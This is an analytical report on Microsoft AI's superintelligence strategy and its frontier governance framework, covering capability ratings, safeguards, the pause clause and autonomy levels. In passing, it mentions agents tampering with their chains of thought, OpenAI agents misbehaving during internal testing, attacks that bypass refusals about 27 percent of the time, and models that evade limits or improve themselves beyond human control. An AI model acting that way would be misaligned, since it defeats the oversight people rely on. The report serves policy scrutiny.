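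MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model, is the clearest departure from the essay. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* says the company first trained it on general-purpose text, including code, academic papers, mathematics and books. The model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* reports a score of 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. It says the result gives the company confidence in a training method whose gains will "generalize to other domains over time". In August, when Microsoft AI opened the model to public preview, its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* recommended the model for a wide range of business tasks.

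In his speech at Build, Suleyman also made the standard case for ever larger general models, one his rivals could have made. He said that intelligence is now a function of computing power, and predicted that within a few years developers would train frontier models with a thousand times more of it.

The model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, is a better fit. The partners plan to train it with the clinic's expertise and anonymised patient data, and to use it first inside the clinic's systems. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI promises that the model will reach a level in clinical reasoning that today's general-purpose systems "simply cannot match". If it does, Suleyman will have his first real evidence that specialising works. But the model will also draw on what Microsoft calls its foundational AI capabilities, so it may turn out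 to be a general model with extra medical training.

Microsoft has specialised more since then. In November 2026, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* announced seven further models. Gerke, in *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic*, contrasts this range of task-specific models with the usual reliance on ever larger language models. Microsoft justifies the range mostly on price. By its own benchmarks, MAI Code 2 delivers 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the cost. The range also includes MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which looks for security flaws in software, checks them and helps to repair them. This is useful to defenders, but the model's narrow focus offers little protection because the skill of finding flaws is just as useful to attackers.

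### How much capability the safer route would cost

Suleyman does not estimate what people would lose without an unlimited superintelligence. At the launch he told Albergotti that giving up capability for control was "a very tough tradeoff". By September 2026 he sounded more relaxed, writing "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control," as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'If this is how AI is developed'*.

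How much benefit a restricted system loses depends on what developers limit. MAI-DxO could take only three kinds of action, but it lost almost no benefit because a diagnosis doesn't need more. If its designers had limited the underlying model's knowledge instead, they might have lost the breadth that made it so accurate. The evidence for restricting what AI systems may do is therefore much stronger than the evidence for restricting what they know.

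Energy is a harder test for domain-specific AI because it spans so many fields. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable power before 2040, and he expects AI to help with new materials, batteries, grid management, carbon removal and nuclear fusion. Separate systems might handle these one by one, but some discoveries come from connecting fields, and the essay gives no reason to think that specialised systems would make those connections. Suleyman also cites Nadella's hope of raising global growth to 10 percent, which seems a lot to expect from a few specialised systems.

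Some people would reject the trade-off altogether. Albergotti quotes the techno-optimist manifesto of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds that slowing AI causes deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The argument has some merit in medicine, where delay does harm patients. But it assumes that faster development would not itself kill people, which Suleyman says nobody can guarantee.

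### Competition and the missing rules

Even if Suleyman is right about all of this, the world would not necessarily become safer when Microsoft builds domain-specific AI, because other companies can go on building the unlimited kind. He acknowledges this in the essay, describing a "collective action problem" in which less safe models may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks that solving it will take coordination between companies and governments, and his own contribution is to be open about his plans with regulators, the public and others in the field. Openness may help to start that coordination, but it doesn't relieve the pressure on Microsoft to loosen its limits if it falls behind.

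Suleyman felt that pressure in the week of the launch. Goldman and Kahn asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation. He answered that "David's totally right, we should accelerate", and added that companies should go as fast as possible as long as they make sure AI doesn't harm people.

The essay doesn't specify that constraint. It contains no threshold of capability or autonomy at which Microsoft would stop, no test for whether a system is domain-specific, and no procedure for deciding. Suleyman writes that questions such as how to be certain of keeping control guide his team "day to day", and promises to explain more in the following months. A statement of purpose doesn't need detailed rules, but without a test, Microsoft can call nearly anything it makes "humanist superintelligence", and at Build it used the name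 for a general reasoning model.

### Critics of the programme

Albergotti notes that a month before the launch, hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for an outright ban on building superintelligence. The word "humanist" will do little to reassure anyone who thinks that people could never control such a system. Suleyman answers that he means a different, more limited kind of system. Yet he also describes AI that will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". An AI that always serves human interests is an aligned AI, so he is promising the result of that research whether or not the research has achieved it.

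Others are sceptical. The column excerpted in Briefly's *Is Microsoft's 'Humanist Superintelligence' vision more than an empty slogan?* dismisses the programme as old ideas under a new name. Blankenhorn (2025), in *Microsoft Walks Back the AI Hype*, sees it as a retreat and calls it "Little AI". UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, accuses Suleyman of playing down how far people had scripted the behaviour of some apparently autonomous AI agents, and points out that he now runs the project meant to keep AI in check. The suspicion is fair, since he benefits if people find AI both frightening and manageable, but it doesn't prove that he is insincere.

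Albergotti offers a more generous explanation. He thinks Suleyman's concern is genuine, since Suleyman voiced it long before ChatGPT, but also that it suits Microsoft's business. Companies hesitate to use unpredictable AI for important work, and in his view Microsoft's customers would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". If he is right, Microsoft has a commercial reason to keep its models under control even when rivals don't. But that reason covers only failures that customers notice, and a system that is reliable at work could still be dangerous in other ways.

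The moral objection is to Suleyman's goal of keeping AI subordinate to people forever, however intelligent it becomes. If such a system had experiences and interests, keeping it subordinate would look a lot like servitude. Suleyman replied in an autumn 2026 essay criticising Anthropic that "AIs do not have rights, feelings or consciousness" and that developers must not train them to act as though they did, according to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*. His fear that such training would make AI harder to control is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether a system would be conscious. Microsoft would also lose valuable property if the law ever gave its models rights, so his conclusion is convenient for his employer.

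Suleyman has since softened his position. In November 2026, Landymore reported that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious, which makes the word "forever" conditional. That evidence may be difficult to get. If Microsoft has trained a model not to act as though it had feelings, the model's behaviour will reveal little about whether it has any, so researchers would have to look for signs of consciousness elsewhere.

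## How the framework assesses a model and when it requires a pause

Unlike Suleyman's essay, the framework has a procedure for deciding when to stop work on a model. Microsoft checks whether a model is in scope, screens it with general benchmarks, examines it more closely if it stands out, rates its dangers, adds safeguards and asks senior executives to approve its release. Microsoft promises to pause if the safeguards can't reduce a danger far enough.

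The 2026 version seems to be the current one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), its yearly account of how it governs AI, links to that version. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the report's publication on 2 September. No later version of the framework has been found.

In the same account, Microsoft writes that the changes of February 2026 "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". In the published rules, however, Microsoft replaced its own criteria for choosing which models to test with a reference to the law, deleted the definition of a key term and dropped a six-month deadline. Its staff may already have been following the new rules, or may still follow the old ones internally, but outsiders can hold the company only to what it publishes.

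### Which models come into scope

Under the 2025 version, Microsoft would test a model if its teams were optimising it for "frontier capabilities", if the company expected it to have them anyway, or if Microsoft pre-trained it with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Pre-training is the first long stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Microsoft called the link between computing power and performance imperfect and said it would revisit the threshold.

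The 2026 version drops all three reasons and bases its scope on "applicable laws" such as those of the EU, California and New York. It doesn't state the thresholds in those laws. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26.

The EU and California laws also count computing power used after pre-training, which Microsoft's old trigger left out. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward it for doing them well. A developer could have stayed under the old trigger by moving effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but can't avoid the new ones that way.

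The EU figure creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model poses none despite its size.

### A model trained with 3×10^25 operations

Suppose Microsoft trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^25 operations and sells it in Europe. Under the 2025 version, the model's training compute alone would not bring it into scope, since it is at most 30 percent of the threshold. Microsoft would have to run the tests if it wanted or expected the model to beat the best in the world, but not if it was building a cheaper model that it expected to lag slightly behind them.

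Under the 2026 version, the model is in scope whatever the team intended, because its compute was three times the EU threshold. It is well below the American thresholds, but one applicable law is enough. If Microsoft kept the model off the European market, the EU duties would presumably not apply, and the model could be exempt from the tests.

| Computing power used in training | 2025 version | 2026 version |
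|---|---|---|
| 7×10^24 (roughly MAI-Thinking-1, without reinforcement learning) | Only if Microsoft sought or expected frontier capabilities | Not on size, unless later training lifts it over 10^25 |
| 3×10^25 | Only if Microsoft sought or expected frontier capabilities | Yes, under EU law |
| 2×10^26 | Yes, if most of it was pre-training | Yes, under EU and Californian law, and under New York's from January 2027 |

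The first row is an estimate. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft says that 34.7 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time and that it trained the base model on 33.55 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7×10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning would have had to add about 3×10^24 more, over 40 percent of the base model's total, to pass the EU line. Microsoft ran that stage for thousands of steps and trained three specialist models in it, so the total could be above or below the line.

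Microsoft's best-known reasoning model may therefore be outside the framework, or only just inside it. If it is inside, Microsoft should publish its risk classification, as it promises in the framework to do for each model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, written for the private preview, doesn't include one. It refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations, and its "acceptable use policy" entry contains only a note that the provider, Microsoft, has not supplied the information.

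The new rule's size threshold is ten times stricter, at least for models sold in Europe, but the rule is weaker for small, efficient models. In 2025 Microsoft had to test such a model if it expected the model to surpass its rivals, and now it has to do so only if the law covers the model. Microsoft has also given up control over the framework's scope. If the Commission raised its threshold, the framework would cover fewer models even if Microsoft didn't change the text.

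Small specialised models are the most likely to fall outside the framework. A model that only finds security flaws could be dangerous even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Microsoft has other rules for such cases, chiefly its Responsible AI Standard, which applies to everything it builds. In its blog post *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft says it applies some of its most rigorous measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. But the promise to pause is in the framework, so it does not cover models outside it.

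### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) brings a model into scope once it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold would be 10^25 operations for the model in the example and, using the estimate above, about 2.3×10^24 for MAI-Thinking-1.

Other companies often keep their training compute secret. When Microsoft doesn't know the figure for another company's model, it assumes 10^25 operations, which sets the threshold at a third of that, about 3.3×10^24. This default makes the rule stricter for very large models. If a model actually took 3×10^26 operations to train, a threshold based on the true figure would be 10^26, thirty times the default. Even so, the default is nearly half the compute Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1, and adapting another company's model to a product would rarely need anything close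 to that.

Microsoft doesn't say whether it adds smaller rounds together. Four rounds of 10 percent each would total 40 percent of the original, but no single round would cross the threshold. The sensible reading is that it does, though Microsoft could have made this clear with one more sentence.

### The first screen

Once a model is in scope, Microsoft runs the leading indicator assessment. This doesn't test for dangerous skills directly. It measures six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors to them:

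- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft chooses benchmarks by three rules. The best models must typically score under 70 percent, the benchmark must measure an advanced ability rather than a practical application such as predicting financial markets, and it must have enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's answers. The 70 percent rule excludes tests that have become too easy to show the difference between a very good model and an exceptional one. It would exclude the AIME mathematics competition, for example, because Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored above 94 percent on two editions. The rule also means Microsoft has to keep finding new tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report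 by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that models were increasingly scoring near the maximum on capability benchmarks in the first half of the year.

Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, when pre-training ends, after the later stages of training, and before deployment. The check after the later stages is new in the 2026 version and is useful because reinforcement learning can change what a model can do. Microsoft then repeats the screen at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

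Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Microsoft defined this as making a significant jump past the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or surpassing the frontier in most of them. Suppose the world's best models scored 60 percent on each ability. A model that scored 63 percent on four of them, a majority, and 55 percent on the other two would have gotten the deeper assessment. A model that scored 75 percent on one and 50 percent on the rest very probably would have too. A model that scored exactly 60 percent on all six would not have.

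That was an odd result, because the third model would be as capable as any in the world. If competing models could already help someone build a weapon, it probably could too, and Microsoft would have had no duty to check. The definition made sense only if existing models were safe, which was easier to believe in February 2025 than it is now.

In the 2026 version, Microsoft kept the phrase but removed the definition. The company can now examine a model that only matches its rivals, which would be an improvement, but it can also decide that a model that surpasses them isn't remarkable enough to examine. Microsoft doesn't publish the names of the benchmarks or the scores that would send a model to the next stage, so outsiders can't tell which way it uses this freedom.

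### The deeper assessment and the rating

In the deeper capability assessment, Microsoft looks for the dangerous skills themselves. The testers try to bring out everything the model can do, because a weaker test might make a dangerous model look harmless. They may fine-tune it for the task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. They should also allow for the resources a realistic attacker would have.

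Microsoft brings in outside evaluators to the extent that a model's risks call for it. Under the 2025 version of the framework it did so "as appropriate", without specifying who judged that. In the 2026 version, internal experts independent of the team that built the model decide, and Microsoft commits to disclosing how far outsiders were involved. These changes are among the clearer improvements. According to its transparency report, Microsoft can call on eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the American and British government bodies that test AI.

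The testers' findings lead to a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability. Microsoft defines the levels in words and gives no numerical thresholds, on the grounds that the science is too young for them. Its scales for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks depend on who would get help, and with what:

| Rating | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
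|---|---|---|
| Low | No answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | Some help for a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Automates parts of simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person |
| High | Meaningful help for an expert with a new threat, or for someone with a scientific education with a known one | Meaningful help for someone of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks |
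| Critical | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or far lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Meaningful help for a low-skilled person in exploiting major flaws, or new ways for well-resourced experts to beat hardened targets |

Advanced autonomy has a scale of its own. Microsoft has not yet set any levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

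Two careful testers could disagree about whether help was "meaningful", but these descriptions are concrete enough to apply in clear cases. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. A Microsoft model with the same skills would be hard to rate below high.

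It might, though, because Microsoft also considers what a model adds to the tools people already have, including models whose weights are public. If a rival published the weights of a model as good as Mythos, an equally good Microsoft model would add little and might get a lower rating. This makes some sense because withholding a model does little good when anyone can download its equal. But every company can use the same reasoning, and if they all measure themselves against one another, their ratings could stay the same while the danger to the public grew.

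The two versions also differ on when Microsoft must repeat the deeper assessment. The 2025 version required it at least once every six months. The 2026 version requires it only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as letting customers fine-tune the model. Microsoft's change log describes this as aligning with emerging industry standards. The old deadline probably wasted effort on models that hadn't changed, but a model's danger also depends on what people have learned to do with it. If someone discovered a prompting technique that doubled an old model's skill at hacking, Microsoft would have to decide whether that counted as a material change. The six-monthly screen might catch the improvement, but only if it showed up in the general benchmarks.

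### Safeguards against theft and misuse

Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft puts security first among these safeguards, because a thief who stole the model's weights could remove its other protections.

For a model rated high, Microsoft aims to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from stealing the weights. It limits who can reach them, encrypts them, uses several layers of protection in case one fails, and has testers pose as thieves. For a model rated critical, Microsoft admits that "further work and investment are needed" before the protections will be good enough. It expects them to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. Since Microsoft has in effect said that it can't yet protect a critical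 model properly, it would be consistent to conclude that it should pause if it found it had one, but the company does not draw that conclusion in the text.

Microsoft then lists four examples of safety measures:

- training the model to refuse harmful requests
- documentation that covers the model's limits and prohibited uses
- monitoring for abuse, with procedures for responding to incidents
- release in phases, starting with trusted users

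It used the last of these for MAI-Thinking-1. According to the transparency report, a select group of customers had access to the model before the public preview.

After adding safeguards, Microsoft rates the model again, this time together with its protections, and aims for low or medium. On the weapons scale, a model that refuses to answer rates low, whatever it knows. That is reasonable while the refusals hold, and Microsoft bases its security measures on the first rating, which refusals don't affect. But someone who got around the refusals could still use the model's full abilities.

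All four measures are aimed at customers and other users. They would do little about a model that misbehaved during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The 2026 version covers this risk less fully than the 2025 version, which mentioned automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought as one of the methods Microsoft used where appropriate. Microsoft removed that sentence seven months before Suleyman told CNBC how worried he was about agents tampering with their chains of thought. The company may well still do this monitoring, since the 2026 list contains only examples.

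Other Microsoft rules come closer to what Suleyman means by containment. Microsoft's transparency report describes verifiable identities for agents, limits on the tools they may use, human approval for irreversible actions and "reliable shutdown mechanisms". Microsoft also acknowledges in the report that the risk of losing control makes guardrails important during testing. These controls belong to its Responsible AI Standard and security rules, where failing to meet them doesn't trigger a pause.

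### Who approves a release

The staff who assessed a model write a recommendation to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The staff have to argue that the safeguards reduce the model's risk to low or medium, that its added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it in a secure and trustworthy way. The officers decide on the recommendation and must also judge whether the staff tried in good faith to find out what the model could do at its best.

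Microsoft doesn't name these officers in the framework, but they are probably Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. According to its later transparency report, the two lead the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. Leaders of the programme also report regularly to a committee of the board. If Smith and Scott are the officers, the people who judge Suleyman's models don't work for him. This is good for safety, because the head of a division has reasons to want its models released. It also means that Suleyman can hold back a model his division builds but may not have the final say on releasing one.

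### The pause clause

Both versions of Microsoft's framework contain the same one-sentence promise to pause. If the company, while applying the framework, identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until safeguards have improved enough to deal with the risk.

A high or critical rating therefore doesn't by itself cause a pause. Microsoft can keep developing a critical model as long as it believes safeguards will work. But the clause refers to risks, not ratings, so it could apply to loss of control even though that capability has no levels yet. Microsoft doesn't say whether a pause would cover one model or all similar work. It also doesn't say who decides that a risk can't be mitigated. The Executive Officers rule on recommendations to release, but a pause during training would come before anyone had written one.

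Microsoft's clause is stronger than its rivals' promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. It also found that Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Microsoft's clause has no such condition. The institute doesn't grade Microsoft, so there is no outside assessment of the clause.

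But the clause has probably constrained Microsoft very little so far. Its own models have trailed the best, and were a few months behind in June 2026 by Suleyman's account. The four rivals retreated as their models approached the danger levels the companies had set. Microsoft has not yet shown that it would do better in that position.

### The pause compared with a ban on building

Suleyman's statements, at their strongest, are about never building certain systems. The table compares that idea with the pause clause.

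| | Pause clause | Ban on building |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Microsoft identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | A developer expects that people couldn't control the system |
| Stage | Any time after testing begins | Before development begins |
| Who decides | Not specified | Not specified; in practice, whoever would build the system |
| When it ends | When safeguards have caught up | On proof of safety in the December 2025 pledge; never in the September 2026 wording |
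| Who can change it | Microsoft | Suleyman, each time he speaks |

The first row matters most, because it determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Suppose Microsoft's testers spend a month on a new model and can't tell whether it would escape its limits. Under the pause clause, Microsoft could continue, because the testers haven't identified a risk that they can't mitigate. Under Suleyman's December 2025 pledge, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, it would have to stop.

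Microsoft has a fair argument for its approach, which it calls "evidence-based". Nobody can prove that a complex model is safe in every situation, so a rule that demands proof might stop much harmless and useful work. Developers also learn more from testing a real model than from speculating about a hypothetical one. Microsoft leaves capabilities it considers longer-term or more speculative to research.

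The argument for a ban is that the evidence might come too late. By the time testers examine a finished model, the company has spent heavily on it and wants it to pass, and the tests may be risky if the model is good at evading limits. Microsoft reduces the problem by screening models during pre-training. It says this allows it to pause and review a model that shows signs of significant improvement, although it doesn't promise to. But the framework doesn't require Microsoft to decide before training starts whether to build the model at all.

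Microsoft has come closer to a refusal in the draft Code of Conduct, which rejects "the race to produce an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade safeguards", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. The passage describes what Microsoft wants to build but does not make anyone responsible for stopping a project.

### What a regulator can enforce

Microsoft can rewrite the pause clause, like the rest of the framework, once its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, has reviewed the change. Since 2026, it has had to discuss possible improvements only every twelve months instead of every six. Microsoft has 30 days to publish a material change, so if it removed the clause, the public might not find out until up to 30 days later.

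The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but California's law makes a published framework closer to an obligation. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If Microsoft found a risk it couldn't mitigate and carried on regardless, it would be breaking the law as well as its own commitment.

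California's law covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. MAI-Thinking-1 used perhaps 7 percent of that before reinforcement learning, so the law may not apply to Microsoft unless the company has a much larger model under way. Even if it does apply, the clause would be hard to enforce. An attorney general would have to show that Microsoft itself had judged a risk impossible to mitigate "sufficiently", and the company could answer that it thought its safeguards were good enough. A million-dollar penalty would also be small for Microsoft.

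The European Commission has more power and doesn't need the clause. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. These powers apply to models on the market, so the Commission could enforce the second half of Microsoft's promise, the pause in deployment, better than the first. None of the three laws forbids training a model, so no regulator has the means to enforce a ban on building one.

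A regulator would also have to know about the problem. Microsoft commits to reporting what the law requires, but a risk that testers found halfway through training might never appear in a public document. The regulator would most likely hear about it from an employee. Microsoft says in its transparency report that it updated its whistleblower policy over the past year, partly to cover concerns about AI.

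## Advanced autonomy and self-improvement in the framework

None of the laws behind the framework lets a regulator forbid Microsoft from building a model, so any limit on autonomous or self-improving AI has to come from the company's own rules. The most relevant rules are the framework's levels for advanced autonomy. Autonomy is awkward to treat as a danger because customers want it, whereas hardly any would buy a model for its knowledge of nerve agents. Many companies would buy a model that can do a programmer's job, and Microsoft AI advertised its November 2026 models on the promise that customers could afford to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work".

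### The four levels

Microsoft defines the levels in an appendix to the 2026 version:

| Level | What the model can do | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software engineering that takes a person less than an hour | Ordinary responsible AI rules |
| Medium | More complex tasks on its own, including software engineering worth a few hours of human labour, but people must step in when complex errors arise or the operating environment changes | Ordinary responsible AI rules |
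| High | Either a range of generalist tasks worth multiple days of a generalist's labour, while correcting complex errors itself, or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts | "Further review and mitigations required" |
| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, fully automated at a fraction of the human labour cost, which greatly accelerates the research | "Further review and mitigations required" |

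Microsoft could release a model at either the high or critical risk level once its Executive Officers accepted that safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. This applies even to a model that could do all of the company's AI research. Work would stop only under the pause clause.

The levels combine the length of a task, the range of tasks, and the model's ability to recover when something goes wrong. These don't always rise together. A model might finish tasks that take ten hours of labour but get stuck whenever someone changes a server setting. Ten hours falls between "a few hours" and "multiple days", so task length doesn't settle the rating, but the model's need for help suggests a medium rating.

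A model can also be rated high for coding alone, with no minimum task length, if it can complete "the vast majority of coding tasks." Microsoft doesn't say whether to measure that majority by number of tasks or by hours of work. If a software team has ninety one-hour tasks and ten forty-hour tasks in a month, a model that completes only the short ones does 90 percent of the tasks but 18 percent of the work, or 90 of 490 hours. A tester might rate it high by the first measure and medium by the second.

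### Placing recent models with METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measure of the tasks that AI can handle. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five, so it is always shorter.

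METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more. If a day's labour is eight hours, the 50% horizons would place these models roughly as follows:

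| Model | 50% horizon | Place on Microsoft's scale, by length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | Border of low and medium |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Between medium and high |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | High, if two days count as "multiple" |

The first three figures predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the figure for Opus 4.5 may be closer to four hours than five.

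A model's rating could depend on whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is used. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours would be at the bottom of the high level by the first measure and the bottom of the medium level by the second. In the framework, Microsoft writes only that the model "can" complete the tasks and gives no success rate.

There is a case for each reading. Microsoft's testers have to bring out the most that a model can do, which suggests that "can" means "can at its best". Succeeding half the time is also good enough when the results are easy to check. If a model succeeds on half its attempts and each attempt is independent, four attempts will produce at least one success about 94 percent of the time. Results in much AI research are easy to check, because an experiment either improves the score or doesn't.

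The lower success rate matters more when mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time and doesn't correct itself will complete a ten-step project correctly only about 11% of the time. An employer wouldn't say that a worker with this record could do the job alone. For self-improvement, the 50% horizon is probably the better guide, while for an agent operating freely in a company's systems, even the 80% horizon is too generous. Microsoft could reasonably use both, but it would have to state that it does.

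Time horizons also cover only part of what the levels describe. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, while the first route to high requires a range of generalist ones. A model that completes long tasks must have recovered from some mistakes along the way, but the horizon doesn't show whether it could cope with a changed environment. Both METR and Microsoft also measure tasks by the human labour they replace, not by how long a model runs unattended. A slow model might run for three days on a job that would take a person an afternoon. Suleyman's worry about systems that operate without asking anyone also concerns running time, which Microsoft's levels don't measure.

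The measurement problem gets worse at the framework's higher levels. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, the minimum that could count as "multiple days", so the best public measure becomes unreliable at about the point where Microsoft's high level begins. Measuring beyond that requires longer tasks and people willing to spend days or weeks on each one for comparison. Microsoft may have such tests, but it hasn't published their names.

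The definitions may also become outdated quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the best models' horizon would grow from three hours to more than twenty in a year. Microsoft has to review the framework only once a year, so it could be assessing new models by definitions written for much weaker agents. The 2026 version's change log lists no change to the autonomy levels.

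### Self-improvement and the critical level

Only the critical level directly addresses self-improvement. The high level is related because a model that codes like an expert can do much of the engineering in AI research, but a model can reach that level without ever working on AI. To reach the critical level, a model must be able to fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human researchers, and greatly accelerate it.

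Full automation is a late threshold for a critical rating. Suppose that improving a model takes a team ten months of sequential work. If AI learns to do nine months of it almost instantly, and people spend the remaining month choosing directions and checking results, progress becomes about ten times as fast. Read literally, the framework still wouldn't rate the model critical, because people do a tenth of the work. Most of the acceleration that makes self-improvement worrying could happen while Microsoft rated the model high.

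The cost condition can have a similar effect. A model that ran the whole research process ten times as fast as the staff, but cost as much as their salaries, wouldn't meet the definition, even though it would be at least as alarming as a cheap one and richer companies would pay for it. Microsoft probably included cost because cheap automation is easier to scale up. A sensible tester would treat the expensive model as critical too, but the framework doesn't require it.

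Suleyman's own concern extends to AI development that is only partly automated. In November 2026 he called AI improving AI a dangerous capability, as Abhijith reported. People could start to lose control of the process well before it is fully automated.

Microsoft's method for building models shows how gradual the change might be. Microsoft AI calls it the "Hill-Climbing Machine", a pipeline for measuring and improving every part of model development. For the first stage of training, Microsoft says its researchers test a change on a series of models of increasing size and compare the results with a baseline. If the evidence holds up as the models grow, they add the change to the next baseline and repeat the process. People run this loop, so it isn't self-improvement in Suleyman's sense. But it is well defined and has a numerical score, which is the sort of work that AI agents learn to do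 first. An agent could begin by running the experiments, then propose the changes, and finally decide which to adopt. The critical level would apply at the end of that sequence, and the framework has no measure of how much of the loop people still run.

### Bringing a skilled model back to medium

Once a model rates high or critical, Microsoft has to bring it back to low or medium. Refusals can do this for biological weapons, where the danger is that someone gets a useful answer. With autonomy, the danger is the skill itself, and a model that refused to do long tasks would be of little use to customers. Refusals also fail fairly often. In Microsoft's tests of MAI-Thinking-1, the most adaptive attacks got past the safeguards about 27 percent of the time, similar to the rate for Claude Opus 4.6.

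Microsoft could train the model to remove the skill. That would be the most honest way to lower the rating but the least attractive commercially, and fine-tuning might restore the skill.

A more likely approach is to limit the system around the model. A medium model needs people to correct complex errors, and Microsoft could impose something similar on a stronger model by making it stop for approval every few hours. Microsoft says its office agent, Copilot Cowork, already needs a user's explicit approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions, and can't reach data that the user can't reach. A high-rated model inside Cowork would be easier to supervise than the same model running freely, though a user who gave sweeping permission at the start would lose much of the benefit.

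Whether an approval button can bring an autonomous model down to medium risk depends on how Microsoft interprets its framework. Microsoft tells staff to consider system-level safeguards when they judge a model's risk. But after adding safeguards, it re-evaluates the model "to ensure capabilities are rated low or medium", and an approval button doesn't reduce a capability. If the rating depends only on the model's capabilities, hardly any safeguard could bring an autonomous model back to medium, and Microsoft would have to keep working on safeguards or pause. If the rating also takes safeguards into account, it describes a product and changes when someone puts the model into a different one.

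The looser reading also relies on Microsoft keeping control of the product. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft would license its models' weights to customers who want to customise them. Approval gates in Microsoft's products would not apply in a system a customer built around those weights. Microsoft could write similar limits into the licence, but would then rely on the customer to keep them.

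Microsoft can also restrict who uses a model. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, the security model is available only in a private preview and only within one Microsoft security system. Access requires extra approval because attackers could also use the model's skills. These limits leave the skills in the model but reduce the number of people who can reach them, which is a good way to deal with outsiders who might misuse it.

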